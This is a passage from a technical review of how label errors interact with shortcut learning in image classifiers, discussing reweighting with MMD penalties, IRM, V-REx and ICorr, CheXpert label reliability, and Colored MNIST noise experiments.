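The task in the second experiment was to distinguish pneumonia from "no finding" in chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The design resembles Makar and D'Amour's, with many healthy women removed and 30% of patients ill, but here 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the training data had pneumonia. Healthy women therefore make up 2.5% of the training set and get a weight of 7. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, another standard image network, and repeated the experiment five times. One test set had the same correlation as the training data. In the other, which they called shifted, half of each sex had pneumonia.

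| Method | AUROC, shifted | AUROC, same as training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| MMD penalty within each class, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MMD penalty, no weights in training | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights and L2 regularisation | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| L2 regularisation only | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Rex (equalises risk across groups, no weights) | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The most informative comparison is between the full method and weighting alone. The difference under shift is 0.06, about three times its standard error, although five runs are not many. The gap to ordinary regularised training is larger but harder to trust. On the unshifted test, a model that recognised the patient's sex perfectly and used nothing else would score about 0.86. The ordinary model could use the same shortcut but reached only 0.71, with a standard error of 0.063. Some of its runs probably trained badly,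 so its score of 0.62 under shift may understate what ordinary training can achieve.

The full method did not remove the shortcut completely either. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.75 between the two test sets. A model that used only signs of pneumonia would score the same on both, because AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is. The within-class penalty gave a more stable but lower score. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that their models still depend somewhat on the attribute, and they recommend human audits where the stakes are high.

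### How reliable the pneumonia labels are

Unlike the birds, the X-rays came with an unknown number of wrong labels. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A program extracted the labels from the summary section of the radiologists' report on each study. It searches for phrases that refer to any of 14 observations, then applies rules to classify each one it finds as confirmed, denied or uncertain. It assigns "no finding" when it classifies no disease as confirmed or uncertain.

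Pneumonia is one of the harder cases because it is a clinical diagnosis that an X-ray can only suggest. In the training data, 15,658 studies are labelled "uncertain" for pneumonia, compared with 4,576 confirmed cases. Irvin and colleagues checked the program against two radiologists who read 1,000 reports. It found almost every mention of pneumonia, with an F1 score of 0.992 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1), but scored only 0.750 at recognising when a report rules pneumonia out.

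Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to look at the X-rays themselves. For 20 CheXpert images labelled as pneumonia, one radiologist agreed with seven labels and the other with three. For 20 images labelled "no finding", they agreed with 17 and 15. The samples are tiny, but even the more lenient radiologist's seven out of 20 is hard to reconcile with a true agreement rate above 60% on pneumonia. Most of the errors seem to come from the program. Across all six classes in the audit, at least one radiologist disputed the label of 70 CheXpert images, and the written report supported the radiologists for 64 of them. In one example, the report's conclusion was "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program recorded pneumonia.

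Better text extraction would solve only part of the problem. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit et al., 2021) compared one radiologist's labels from the reports with other radiologists' labels from the images, for the 500 studies in the CheXpert test set. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average over eight conditions was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain cases were treated, and the value for "no finding" was 0.29. (Pneumonia was too rare to include.) The labels differ partly because the radiologist writing a report knows the patient's history, and because the report's summary often leaves out findings that don't matter for treatment.

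The pneumonia experiment was therefore probably a test on very noisy labels, although Makar and colleagues did not design it as one. Weights and penalty together still worked better than weights alone, which is mildly encouraging. But we can't tell how much harm the errors did without knowing the error rate, and none of these audits gives separate pneumonia error rates for men and women. The researchers also split the same data into training and test sets, so a model that learned to repeat the program's mistakes would be scored as correct when it made them.

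### More than one attribute

The original method handles one attribute with two values. For an attribute with m values, Makar and colleagues suggest adding one MMD term for each pair of values, which gives 15 terms for the six combinations of race and gender sometimes used with CheXpert. They also suggest replacing the MMD with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence that works for variables of any type.

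*Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) takes up the second suggestion and also drops the requirement that the developer know which attribute is the shortcut. The method starts from a long list of auxiliary labels, such as a patient's age, sex, medical history and the type of camera. Only labels that affect the image and are correlated with the class can create a shortcut. Weighting on every label would be wasteful, and often impossible. With two classes, two yes-or-no attributes make eight groups, but twelve make 8,192, most of them empty in any realistic dataset.

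Their method has four steps:

1. Discard every auxiliary label that is independent of the class once the other auxiliary labels are known.
2. Of the rest, keep those that the image still depends on, given the class and the other auxiliary labels. Tests of this kind lose power when one of the variables is an entire image, so Zheng and Makar first train a model to predict the auxiliary labels from the image, then test its predictions in place of the image.
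3. Calculate weights for the attributes that remain. With many groups, simple counting is unreliable. Zheng and Makar instead shuffle the class labels, which breaks every correlation with the attributes, and train a classifier to distinguish shuffled examples from real ones. If it gives a combination of class and attributes a 90% chance of being shuffled, the combination is nine times as common without the correlation, and its weight is 9.
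4. Train with these weights and a weighted HSIC penalty.

Zheng and Makar tested this on bird images with 12 auxiliary labels. Two of the labels, the background and small black patches that imitated a camera fault, were real shortcuts. The other ten influenced the class but not the image. The method picked out only the two shortcuts in all ten runs. When they ran the tests on the raw images instead, they found both shortcuts in one run and only one shortcut in the other nine. The full method also had the highest AUROC when they reversed the correlations.

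Their second experiment is less convincing. The task was to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale, with artificial black patches as the only shortcut. When they reversed the correlation, the method scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for weighting alone. The standard error of the method's score is 0.026, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, although Zheng and Makar write that the method "vastly outperforms" the others. As in the earlier work, the only label errors were random changes to 1% of the labels, even though the first two steps now also rely on the class labels to decide what counts as a shortcut.

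More recent work keeps the causal graph and changes the tool. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) is a software library for data from several sources, such as hospitals, where the link between source and label may change. It builds on the within-class independence that Makar and colleagues found hard to enforce in small batches. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Makar and three co-authors leave the trained model as it is and correct its predictions in use. They show that, in the anti-causal graph, a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly differs from the ideal predictor f\* in a simple way:

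logit f(x) = logit f\*(x) + log [ P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0) ],

where s is the value of the shortcut in x, and the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). With a 90% correlation, the extra term is log 9 or −log 9. An input whose relevant content leaves the two classes equally likely would therefore get a probability of 90% or 10%, depending only on the shortcut. To cancel the term, another language model rewrites the input once for each value of the shortcut, for instance with different names and pronouns, and the method averages the predictions. Even a plain average ranks the inputs in the same order as f\* would, so it has the same AUROC, although its probabilities are generally off. The correction needs no labelled data, but it leaves in place whatever the model learned from wrong class labels during training.

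## Why wrong labels push a model towards the shortcut

With unlimited data, symmetric label errors would not push a model further towards a shortcut. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the best prediction for a clear photograph of a waterbird is a 75% chance of "waterbird", so the more likely class is still the right one. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, prove this for ordinary training with any error rate below 50%. They then show how label errors do harm when the training set is finite and the model is large enough to memorise the wrong labels.

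### The cost of memorising a label

Their analysis concerns a linear classifier, f(x) = wᵀx, with n training examples and far more input features than examples. It divides the features into three kinds:

- Invariant features predict the true class everywhere, like the appearance of the bird.
- Spurious features agree with the true class in a share γ of the training examples, like the background.
- Nuisance features are random noise that differs from example to example, like the exact pattern of leaves in one photograph. There are d_nui of them, each with variance σ²_nui.

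The classifier can use the nuisance features to memorise individual examples. Random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so adding β times one example's noise to the weights changes the prediction for that example while barely affecting the rest. Each memorised example adds about C = β² · d_nui · σ²_nui to the squared length of the weights, ‖w‖².

This length matters because many different weights fit such a training set perfectly, and gradient descent on the logistic loss converges towards the direction of the shortest weights that fit every example with a fixed margin. Qiao and Low therefore compare the length of the invariant classifier, which uses the invariant and nuisance features, with that of the shortcut classifier, which uses the spurious and nuisance features. Both can match every recorded label, but they have to memorise different examples.

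The invariant classifier has to memorise all nη mislabelled examples. The shortcut classifier has to memorise the correctly labelled minority examples and the mislabelled majority examples, n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η) in total. It doesn't have to memorise the mislabelled minority examples, because their backgrounds match the recorded labels, as when a landbird on water is labelled "waterbird".

Subtracting one count from the other gives their Theorem 4.2. With high probability, the shortcut classifier has the shorter weights (or equally short ones) if

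‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

Here w_inv is the part of the invariant classifier's weights that acts on the invariant features, and w_spu is the part of the shortcut classifier's weights that acts on the spurious features. The left side is the extra weight needed to use the invariant features, which Qiao and Low assume are at least as hard to learn. The right side is the memorisation that the invariant classifier avoids. For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, it shrinks as follows:

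| Error rate η | Memorised by the invariant classifier | Memorised by the shortcut classifier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10C |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8C |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5C |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2C |

Only the ten minority examples affect the threshold, because both classifiers have to memorise the mislabelled majority examples. At an error rate of 25%, an average of 7.5 minority examples are labelled correctly and count against the shortcut, while 2.5 are labelled wrongly and count in its favour, which leaves a net five against it. Qiao and Low therefore suggest that label noise reduces the effective number of minority examples. By the same calculation, the 240 minority images in Waterbirds would count as 120 at the same error rate.

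The theorem rules out a purely invariant solution when its condition holds, but it does not establish how much a trained model will rely on the shortcut. The model may not use the shortcut alone, because, as Qiao and Low point out, a classifier that combines the shortcut with some of the invariant features can be shorter than either of the two they compare.

### The simulation, and what more data does

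In one experiment, a logistic regression was trained on 1,000 artificial examples with γ = 0.99, each with five invariant features, five spurious ones and 3,000 nuisance features. Without label errors, the model classified new minority examples almost perfectly. As the share of wrong labels rose, its error grew much faster on the minority groups than on the majority groups, and its decision boundary tilted towards the spurious features. The shortcut classifier had a larger weight norm than the classifier based on invariant features when there was no label noise, but tended to have the smaller norm as noise increased.

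This supports the argument's direction better than its exact threshold. Qiao and Low made the invariant and spurious features equally noisy and equally numerous, so the left side of the inequality should be small. The theorem alone doesn't explain why the shortcut classifier became the shorter one in that case.

The threshold also grows with n, which suggests that more data should help. In the simulation, more data reduced test errors in all groups despite the wrong labels. But in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that in another linear model trained with wrong labels, more data improved accuracy on data of the same kind as the training set but reduced it on shifted data.

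The two results differ in what changes at test time. In Qiao and Low's simulation, only the link between shortcut and class changes. The nuisance features remain random, so the weights used to memorise wrong labels have little systematic effect. Sanyal and colleagues let the nuisance features shift in a consistent direction. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model that memorises them puts weight on more nuisance features, all of which then shift together. More data therefore helps when only the background changes, but may not help if cameras or image processing change too.

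Memorisation also undermines the usual practice of choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the class. When half the labels were noisy and the networks fitted them perfectly, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together. They still did, though less closely, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network prevented a perfect fit to the noisy labels.

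### Does the model learn the shortcut first?

Qiao and Low assume that training first reaches a solution based on the shortcut. The model can then reduce its remaining errors either by memorising examples or by learning the invariant features, and wrong labels reduce the benefit of learning those features.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate this choice in a linear model with no label errors. The spurious feature is correct for 90% of the training examples and has a larger scale than the invariant feature, so the model learns it faster. If the examples have no individual noise to memorise, the model starts with the shortcut but switches to the invariant feature because the shortcut fails on the minority examples. With individual noise, it memorises the minority examples instead. The training loss then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes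 the model to abandon the shortcut. They prove that, under certain conditions, its predictions for new examples follow the spurious attribute with a probability approaching 1. This failure can therefore happen without wrong labels, although they are a further cause of it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) also provide some support beyond linear models in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which analyses a two-layer neural network. The true class depends on whether two input bits are equal, and a third bit, the shortcut, usually matches the class. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once it confidently classifies the majority examples, where the shortcut matches the class, their gradients shrink and the network learns the true rule more slowly. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data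 to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

That proof assumes fresh data at every step, so the network can't memorise examples. It also assumes that there is no label noise and that the share of minority examples approaches zero as the number of input bits grows. For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

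In real data, the shortcut isn't always the easier feature. Qiao and Low suggest that in CelebA a person's gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair, in which case the left side of their inequality could be negative and the theorem would not apply. They also assume that the invariant features separate the true classes perfectly. They argue that one can treat an imperfect feature as a perfect one with some label noise, but acknowledge that this doesn't cover every case. This treatment doesn't fit well with the human errors that Wei and colleagues found, which cluster in images that look alike, so a model can learn them as a pattern without memorising each one.

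An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights may not fix this, because the shortcut classifier may have smaller weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) found a related problem for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. At the penalty strength that gives the lowest loss on test data like the training data, strengthening the penalty further makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation.

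### Penalties that use environment labels

Some methods discourage the shortcut by labelling each example with the environment it came from, such as a hospital or a camera site, instead of the attribute. Environment labels are often easier to obtain than attribute labels. They help if the shortcut is more reliable in some environments than in others, because the model can then learn which features work equally well in all of them.

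Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), looks for a representation Φ for which one classifier w is optimal in every environment at once. This is hard to optimise directly, so most implementations use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w as a multiplier of 1 and minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive if making all predictions in an environment slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss there. V-REx, which applies the same idea as the Rex method in the pneumonia experiment, penalises differences in loss directly:

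Σ_e R_e(f) + λ · Var_e(R_e(f)).

Qiao and Low show how the IRM penalty can resist memorisation by calculating its gradient for a single example. Let φ be the model's output before it becomes a probability, and σ(φ) the resulting probability of class 1. The IRMv1 gradient is then the ordinary gradient multiplied by

α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − y].

Suppose the recorded label is y = 1 and λ = 100. Ordinary training raises φ without limit. Under IRMv1, α becomes negative once φ exceeds about 0.01, and the update then lowers φ. At φ = 0.5, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of 62%, α is about −25. It becomes positive again only when that probability exceeds about 78%. To memorise a wrong label, the model would have to get through this range, where the updates lower φ.

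Correctly labelled examples face the same barrier. Qiao and Low suspect that patterns shared by most examples can overcome it but individual errors can't, though they do not prove this. Their calculation also treats a single example as an entire environment. The actual penalty squares an average over many examples, so one example's contribution can cancel another's.

V-REx multiplies the gradient from each environment by 2λ(R_e − R̄) + 1, where R_e is the loss in that environment and R̄ is the average loss over the environments. With λ = 100, this factor is negative when the loss in an environment is more than 0.005 below the average. If the model memorises wrong labels in one environment and its loss there drops that far, the next updates raise the loss again.

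Nothing in Group DRO stops the model from memorising wrong labels, because memorising one always lowers a loss. Its focus on the worst group slows memorisation at first, but this advantage disappears if training runs long enough.

### The Colored MNIST experiments

Qiao and Low tested these predictions on Colored MNIST, with label error rates from 0 to 25% instead of the usual 25%. The colour matched the label in 90% of the examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test examples. They trained a small image network for 5,000 steps. The comparison included Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last column shows how often the models reproduced the wrong labels in the training set.

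| Method | Test accuracy, no errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 15% errors | 25% errors | Wrong labels reproduced, 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 89.2% | 77.8% | 63.1% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Mixup | 97.3% | 90.8% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 24.7% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO | 97.3% | 91.1% | 84.5% | 74.9% | 48.3% | 54.5% |
| V-REx | 96.7% | 90.9% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 57.8% | 41.2% |
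| IRM | 96.8% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 26.8% |

Without label errors, the strong colour correlation hardly affected any of the methods. With 25% of the labels wrong, ordinary training did worse than guessing, and the methods that reproduced fewer wrong labels were more accurate. When Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps at this error rate, ordinary training, Mixup and Group DRO memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx still mostly did not. Memorising every label would reduce both the loss and the penalty to zero in every environment, so the penalties do not rule out that solution, but they seem to keep training from reaching it.

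The size of the effect is less certain. IRM's 73.2% has a standard error of 9.1 points over three trials, and the researchers chose the settings using a small sample from the test distribution, which developers often lack. The test labels may contain the same errors, which would explain why no method scored above 1 − η at any error rate. If so, IRM was close to the 75% that a perfect digit classifier would reach. The measure of memorisation is also imperfect because, in the usual version of the dataset, the colour follows the recorded label, so a model can reproduce many wrong labels from the colour alone.

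A small penalty on the training data doesn't guarantee good test performance either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) compares variants of IRM on Colored MNIST that reach similar penalties in training but differ clearly in test performance. The advantage of IRM and V-REx also did not carry over to Waterbirds and CelebA, where Qiao and Low found that no method was consistently best.

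Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, give a more general reason for caution. For a linear model with two training environments, they prove that in some settings any method that fits all the training data with a margin, however small, has an error rate of at least 50% for some strength of the shortcut. This holds even when the method uses the environment labels and all the class labels are right. In the same settings, a two-stage method succeeds without fitting the data perfectly. Because separation reduces to the same mathematical condition in their model, the result also applies to penalties that enforce separation. In their simulations, several popular invariance methods fitted the training data perfectly when the model was large enough. Penalties of this kind therefore need something, such as early stopping, to keep the model from fitting every label.

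### When the noise differs between environments

IRM and V-REx also assume that the ideal predictor does equally well in every environment. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) examines a case where this assumption fails because some environments have more noise in the inputs, such as snow partly covering a dog, rather than in the labels. The ideal predictor then has a higher loss in the noisier environment, and V-REx penalises it for the difference.

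A linear model with two inputs illustrates this. The invariant input matches the label 90% of the time, and the spurious input matches it 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. With different amounts of input noise and a very strong penalty, both IRMv1 and V-REx produce a model that outputs zero for every example. Its loss is 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the ideal predictor. IRMv1 fails in this example even without input noise, because it relies more on the spurious input than ordinary training does.

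Their alternative, ICorr, penalises differences in the correlation between prediction and label:

Σ_e R_e(f) + λ · Var_e(ρ_e), with ρ_e = E_e[(f(x) − E_e[f(x)]) · y].

Input noise that is independent of the label averages out of ρ_e, so the ideal predictor incurs no penalty. Jin and colleagues tested ICorr on Colored MNIST with random noise (variance 0.5) added to the images of one training environment. Over 100 runs, ICorr averaged 53.7% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 43.2% for V-REx, 36.9% for IRMv1 and 35.4% for ordinary training. Without the added noise, ICorr, V-REx and IRMv1 all scored between 67% and 69%. ICorr did best under noise, but 53.7% is only slightly better than guessing between two classes.

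Wrong labels cause the same problem for V-REx if the error rate differs between environments, because the ideal predictor then disagrees with more of the recorded labels in one environment than in another. ICorr does not solve this version of the problem. With the classes coded as −1 and +1, randomly flipping a share η_e of the labels multiplies ρ_e by 1 − 2η_e. Error rates of 10% and 20% would reduce the ideal predictor's correlation to 0.8 and 0.6 times its value with correct labels, and ICorr would penalise the difference.

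## How label errors mix up the groups

Even when every label is equally likely to be wrong, the wrong labels are not spread evenly over the groups used in training. A wrong class label moves an example into another observed group, so a landbird on land that is labeled a waterbird is counted as a waterbird on land. Because the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups, mislabeling a small share of a majority group can add enough wrong examples to a minority group to outnumber the correct ones.

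### The mislabelled share of a minority group

The following is an original calculation for a simplified case, not a published result. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and the attribute matches the true class in a share ρ of the examples. Someone then flips each class label with probability η, whatever the group. Two kinds of examples end up in the observed minority groups:

- true minority examples with correct labels, which are a share (1 − η)(1 − ρ) of all the data,
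- true majority examples with flipped labels, which are a share ηρ.

The mislabelled share of an observed minority group is therefore

ηρ / (ηρ + (1 − η)(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | η = 1% | η = 5% | η = 10% | η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4% | 17% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 32% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 50% | 68% | 83% |

Half of the observed minority is mislabelled when the error rate η equals the true minority's share of the data, 1 − ρ. The observed majority groups are still almost all correctly labelled, with only 1.2% of their labels wrong when ρ = 0.9 and η = 10%.

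Waterbirds is a harder case because waterbirds are also the rarer class. If 10% of its training labels were flipped, about 350 landbirds on land would join the 50 waterbirds on land that kept their correct label, so 87% of the birds in that labeled group would be landbirds. In the other minority group, landbirds on water, 39% of the labels would be wrong. Even with an error rate of 1%, 39% of the birds labeled as waterbirds on land would be landbirds.

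### What happens to the weights

Makar and colleagues define their weights with the true class Y. A developer who has only Ỹ will calculate P(Ỹ)P(V)/P(Ỹ, V) instead. Let r be the share of examples in which the attribute matches the recorded label:

r = (1 − η)ρ + η(1 − ρ).

In the balanced case, the weights are 1/(2r) for the observed majority groups and 1/(2(1 − r)) for the observed minority groups. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 20%, r is 0.74, so the minority weight is 1.9, compared with 5 if the labels were correct.

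These weights make the recorded label independent of the attribute, as intended, but they remove only a small part of the correlation between the true class and the attribute. After weighting, half of the images with water backgrounds have the label "waterbird", and 97% of those really are waterbirds. The other half have the label "landbird", but 69% of those are waterbirds too. Waterbirds therefore make up 83% of the weighted images on water, compared with 90% before weighting and 50% in the unconfounded distribution.

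The next table gives results for ρ = 0.9 at several error rates. The last two columns show what share of the weight on each kind of waterbird image belongs to correctly labeled images.

| Error rate η | Minority weight | Waterbirds among images on water, after weighting | Weight on correct label, waterbirds on water | Weight on correct label, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
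| 1% | 4.6 | 54% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 66% | 76% | 99% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 74% | 66% | 98% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 83% | 58% | 92% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 87% | 55% | 82% |

Flipping 10% of the labels in the actual Waterbirds training set would reduce the weight for waterbirds on land from almost 15 to about 2.5. The 50 correctly labelled images in that group would then count as 128, whereas the group would have 825 images in the unconfounded distribution.

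The recorded data gives the developer no sign of this. With ρ = 0.9 and 20% of the labels wrong, the shortcut matches 90% of the true labels but only 74% of the recorded ones, so it looks weaker than it is. The weights are also less extreme, so the usual estimate of the effective sample size for 1,000 images rises from 360 with correct labels to 770 with the recorded ones.

### What survives with unlimited data

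The weighted loss is less fragile than these numbers suggest. For a waterbird on water, the images with the correct label outweigh those with the wrong one by an amount proportional to

(1 − η)/r − η/(1 − r) = (1 − ρ)(1 − 2η) / (r(1 − r)).

This lead is positive for every error rate below one half, so with unlimited data the weighted majority of labels is still right. The lead is larger for waterbirds on land. The factor (1 − ρ)(1 − 2η) also appears in Theorem 4.2 of Qiao and Low, where it measures the memorisation that the invariant classifier avoids.

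The result also holds for unclear images. Suppose a bird is somewhat more likely to have a particular blurred appearance if it is a waterbird. After weighting, the most common recorded label for images with that appearance is then "waterbird" on both backgrounds. The best model under the weighted loss therefore classifies every image as it would under the unconfounded distribution, at least in the balanced case.

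Its probabilities do change with the background. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 20%, it gives a clear waterbird a 58% chance of being a waterbird when the background is water and a 92% chance when it is land. It has learned how reliable the weighted labels are on each background, so it uses the attribute in the opposite direction to the original shortcut. Its logistic loss therefore varies even though its error rate is invariant.

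The correct label also outweighs the wrong one by only a small margin. For waterbirds on water, the margin is 17 percentage points, whereas it would be 60 without weights. A model trained on a finite sample can easily end up predicting the wrong label, especially if the model is large enough to memorise individual labels.

### The penalty now works against the true signal

The MMD penalty has no such protection. It is meant to be zero for a predictor that uses only the bird, but that requires the same mix of species on both backgrounds. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 20%, waterbirds make up 83% of the weighted images on water and 17% of those on land. Even a perfect representation of the bird will therefore differ between the two backgrounds, and the penalty will count that difference as if it came from a shortcut.

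Suppose a predictor uses only the bird and labels a share p₁ of waterbirds and a share p₀ of landbirds as "waterbird". The shares of "waterbird" predictions on the two backgrounds then differ by (0.83 − 0.17)(p₁ − p₀). This difference is zero only if p₁ = p₀, which means the predictor can't distinguish the classes.

A predictor that also uses the background can do better, but not by much. Suppose it labels half of the weighted images on each background "waterbird" and classifies every minority image correctly. Waterbirds make up 83% of the weighted images on water, but only 50% of those images may receive that label, so the predictor has to label 40% of the waterbirds as landbirds. Any predictor that satisfies the penalty exactly has an average accuracy of at most 60% on the two majority groups.

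A moderate penalty would allow a compromise between this and the loss. But Makar and colleagues use large penalty strengths, and they discard any model whose weighted MMD differs significantly from zero on the validation data. If the validation labels have the same errors, this step can reject the ideal model and keep one that has learned to use the background to compensate.

Their bird experiment, with 1% of the labels flipped, is a mild test of this problem. If the correlation was 90% and the labels were flipped after the backgrounds were assigned, exact independence would still allow up to 92% accuracy in the majority groups. The benefits of the penalty could easily hide a loss of accuracy that small. With 10% of the labels flipped, the limit would be 67%.

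### Conditioning on the recorded label does not help

A penalty applied within each class needs no weights, but label errors still affect it. The causal graph justifies the penalty for any correlation between class and attribute, provided the penalty conditions on the true class. In training, it can condition only on the recorded class, which may be wrong.

Of the images recorded as waterbirds, again with ρ = 0.9 and η = 20%, 97% of those on water actually show waterbirds. On land, only 31% do, because most of that observed group consists of mislabelled landbirds. The difference of 67 percentage points equals the difference between backgrounds after weighting, because in the balanced case both are the mislabelled share of the observed minority groups minus that of the observed majority groups.

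The within-class penalty is at least as strict. If the predictions are independent of the background among recorded waterbirds and among recorded landbirds, they are also independent of it in the weighted data, where each recorded class makes up half of each background. The 60% limit therefore applies here too. Conditioning on the true class would solve the problem, but only for examples whose labels someone has checked.

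### When the attribute follows the recorded label

So far the attribute has been linked to the true class, and the errors have come later. This is the natural order when someone labels photographs that already exist, since the background was there before the annotator made a mistake. Colored MNIST works the other way round. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which introduced the dataset, describes three steps:

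1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose the colour by flipping the final label with a probability of 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The colour therefore depends on the label after flipping. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the same order of steps. Once the recorded label is known, the colour gives no further information about the digit. In every observed group, 25% of the labels are wrong, and the contamination formula doesn't apply.

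The remedies then work as they would with correct labels. Weights that make the recorded label independent of the colour also make the digit independent of it, so a penalty on the weighted data does not conflict with recognising digits. The within-class penalty does not conflict with it either, because red and green images with the same recorded label contain the same mix of digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* makes the related point that methods which match the distribution of predictions within each class across environments could in principle solve this task as well as IRM does.

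The recorded label effectively replaces the true class in the causal argument, and the errors only limit how accurately anyone can predict it, to 75% here. In the original experiments, a network that received only greyscale images reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ordinary training.

This explains why Group DRO, which usually has trouble with wrong labels, does so well here. Jo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% and an average of 74.8%. A perfect digit classifier would be expected to score 75% in each group, though its lowest score would be slightly below that because of sampling variation. Group DRO therefore comes within about two points of the maximum even though a quarter of the training labels are wrong.

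Ordinary training's average test accuracy of 12.9% suggests that this version of the dataset uses the original order, in which the labels are flipped before the digits are coloured. The colours match the class in 80% of the training examples. If the flips come first, the colour predicts the recorded label better than the digit does (80% against 75%), so a model trained on both should follow the colour whenever they disagree and do very badly on the test set, where the correlation is reversed. If the flips came after the colouring, the colour would match only 65% of the recorded labels, and ordinary training would probably produce a model that relies more on the digit.

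Under that second order, 57% of the labels in the observed minority groups would be wrong, so a perfect digit classifier would match only 43% of the training labels there. A method that focuses on the worst observed group would therefore push the model away from the correct labels.

Other results on the dataset fit the same explanation, although the scores vary. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports worst-group accuracy of 68.6% for Group DRO, 66.0% for giving rare groups more weight, and 0.0% for ordinary training. The paper's own method, LISA, reached 73.3% by blending pairs of images that share a label but not a colour, or a colour but not a label. Two other methods, DomainMix and Fish, stayed below 50%, so equal contamination doesn't guarantee success.

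In experiments by Jo and colleagues on Waterbirds, where any label flips are added after the backgrounds are set, 10% of wrong labels reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 72.9%. Label errors are two and a half times as frequent in Colored MNIST, yet Group DRO's accuracy there seems to stay close to the ceiling. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it shows why the good result on Colored MNIST, which the paper lists as a benchmark with label noise, is weak evidence of how Group DRO copes with annotation errors.

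### Which order applies to real data

In real datasets, an attribute can depend on the recorded label if people act on that label. For example, a hospital might move patients diagnosed with pneumonia to a ward with a different X-ray machine. The machine would then be correlated with the recorded diagnosis, even for patients who were misdiagnosed.

Selecting the data can have the same effect. In their pneumonia experiment, Makar and colleagues created the correlation with sex by leaving out many women without the disease, and they had only the recorded labels to choose by. This kind of selection changes the sizes of the observed groups but not the share of errors in each. If the labels were originally about equally reliable for men and women, the majority recorded as healthy could not have filled the minority groups with mislabeled cases. That may partly explain why the weights and penalty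 still helped with such unreliable labels. The same error rate could do more damage in a hospital where the disease itself was correlated with sex before anyone wrote a report.

A small audit can distinguish the two cases. An expert relabels a random sample from each observed group, because a random sample of the whole dataset would contain few minority examples. The developer then compares the groups' error rates. Similar rates suggest that the attribute follows the recorded label. If the errors are concentrated in the minority groups, the attribute probably follows the true class, although annotators misled by the background can produce the same pattern.

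### Reading noise sweeps on Colored MNIST

Researchers often measure the effect of label errors by varying η on Colored MNIST. The results depend on whether the colours are assigned before or after the labels are flipped. The table assumes that the colour matches the label it follows in 85% of the training examples, the average of the two usual environments.

| Error rate η | Digit matches recorded label | Colour matches it, flips first | Colour matches it, flips later | Wrong labels in minority groups, flips first | Wrong labels in minority groups, flips later |
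|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 85% | 81.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 90% | 85% | 78% | 10% | 39% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% | 74.5% | 15% | 50% |
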